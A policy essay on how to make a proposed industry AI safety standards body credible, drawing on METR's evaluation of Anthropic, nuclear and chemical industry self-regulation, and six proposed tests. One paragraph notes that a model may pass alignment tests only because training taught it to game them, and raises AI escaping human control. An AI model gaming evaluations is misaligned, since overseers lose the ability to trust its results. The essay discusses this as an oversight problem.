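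The objection that METR lacks authority is right. METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, and it acknowledged in November that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another. One member of METR's November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which is a reasonable way to handle it.

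Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests.

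Cotra proposes that evaluators investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who gain less from speed, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, but a scientist who reads an evaluator's report should only have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, not its judgement on hard questions.

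This is the best available answer to the researchers' doubts, but the November redactions show how hard it is to put into practice. A shared organisation could do better by letting a few independent scientists see everything, as long as no developer chose them. The scientists could then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion.

### Six tests of credibility

These cases suggest six things to look for in the founding agreement of a shared AI safety organisation. The table shows how well three earlier arrangements provided them.

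| Test | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Yes, as a condition of membership | No outside inspections | Broad, but Anthropic could narrow it |
| Multiyear money tied to access | Partly, since members pay and accept inspections | No | METR accepted no payment |
| Duty to adopt or explain | Plants have to respond to findings | A promise that members checked themselves | No |
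| Power to publish bad news | No, but it can tell other executives | No | Yes for conclusions, much less for evidence |
| Cost for leaving | High, because of insurance | Loss of trade group membership | Probably some bad publicity |
| Outside review | The NRC inspects the same plants | None at first | Readers can check only part of the work |

The agreement should guarantee access to unreleased models from the start of training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, evaluators currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The organisation's staff should also decide what to examine. A member able to cancel a check halfway through, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, could cancel whichever one worried it most.

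Members should promise money for several years and tie it to the inspectors' access. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends putting both into the same agreement so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. For example, a member might owe three years of contributions when it joined. If it then shut the inspectors out, it would lose its votes and its certificate but still have to pay. Without such a link, a company could look cooperative by continuing to fund research while hiding its newest model.

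A duty to adopt or explain requires a member to use a recommended method by a set date or publish its reasons for refusing. Britain has had a similar rule for the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found that more companies complied over time, but that the rest often gave standard explanations containing very little information for investors. An AI body could have its scientists publish a reply to each explanation. Once the evidence for a method is strong enough, the body should make that method compulsory.

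The organisation needs the power to publish bad news, so no member should be able to veto a finding. A member could still ask an independent panel to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the published version should state what kind of evidence was removed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't meet this standard, but it still does useful work because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its own findings. An AI organisation without a comparable regulator would have to meet the standard itself.

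Leaving has to carry a penalty, or a member will go as soon as a rule works against its interests. A company that leaves could lose its deposit, its insurance or its right to sell to governments that require a certificate. The organisation should also announce the departure and keep its inspectors in place for a notice period of, say, six months, so that the other members have time to find out whether the company is leaving to race. The penalties should not be so high that developers refuse to join, so it may be better to start with a modest deposit and raise it as the organisation proves useful.

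Finally, outsiders should review the organisation itself. American medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results only the examiner knows. Independent scientists could similarly plant flaws in some of the models they give the organisation, without saying which, and publish how many flaws it found. An organisation that missed the planted flaws would clearly need better tests, though finding them would not prove that it could find natural ones.

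The organisation could also gain researchers' trust by not overstating its results. The Council on Foreign Relations article advises it to say plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional. It should also certify how a developer monitors its models over time, because a certificate based on a single test goes out of date when the model changes.

### Is a weak body better than none?

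In September 2026, Microsoft founder Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stan reported that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and former British deputy prime minister, also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves, in remarks at a conference in Amsterdam. Kahn collected similar objections in July, when Demis Hassabis proposed his standards body. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that most technology companies don't have the capacity to regulate themselves and that conflicts of interest were inevitable.

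The history of the nuclear and chemical industries largely supports these critics. Voluntary promises did not make chemical companies cut pollution faster, and INPO had the backing of a regulator and an insurer. Even FINRA, which has a federal supervisor, faces accusations of leniency.

Supporters reply that the alternative may be nothing. Kahn doubted that FINRA was the best model, but thought it might be the closest thing to AI regulation the Trump administration would accept. The Council on Foreign Relations article lists serious gaps in the plan for a standards body and argues that they are reasons to design it well, not to delay it.

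The reply is convincing if a weak body doesn't make a stronger one less likely. But politicians may feel less need to act once the industry appears to have dealt with the problem. Suppose that, without a voluntary body, there is a 30% chance of a strict law that would reduce the risk by 60%, which gives an average reduction of 18%. Suppose also that a voluntary body lowers the chance of the law to 10%. If the body itself reduces the risk by 20% whenever there is no law, the average reduction is 24%, so it is worth having. If it reduces the risk by only 10%, the average falls to 15%, and the public would be better off without it.

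The numbers are made up, but they show why an imperfect body may be worth supporting while one that exists only for show is not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, takes a sensible middle position. According to Kahn, he told reporters he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as well as independent audits. Founders could write a date for the move to compulsory rules into the agreement and promise not to use the organisation's existence as an argument against legislation.

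### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning does not yet clearly pass any of the six tests. Its reported plan to certify outside auditors would improve on Responsible Care's early practice of having members check themselves. But the reports mention neither a right to publish bad results nor a penalty for leaving. Without a government supervisor, the Authority would start out closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It could still pass most of the tests if the three companies signed a stricter contract before it opens.
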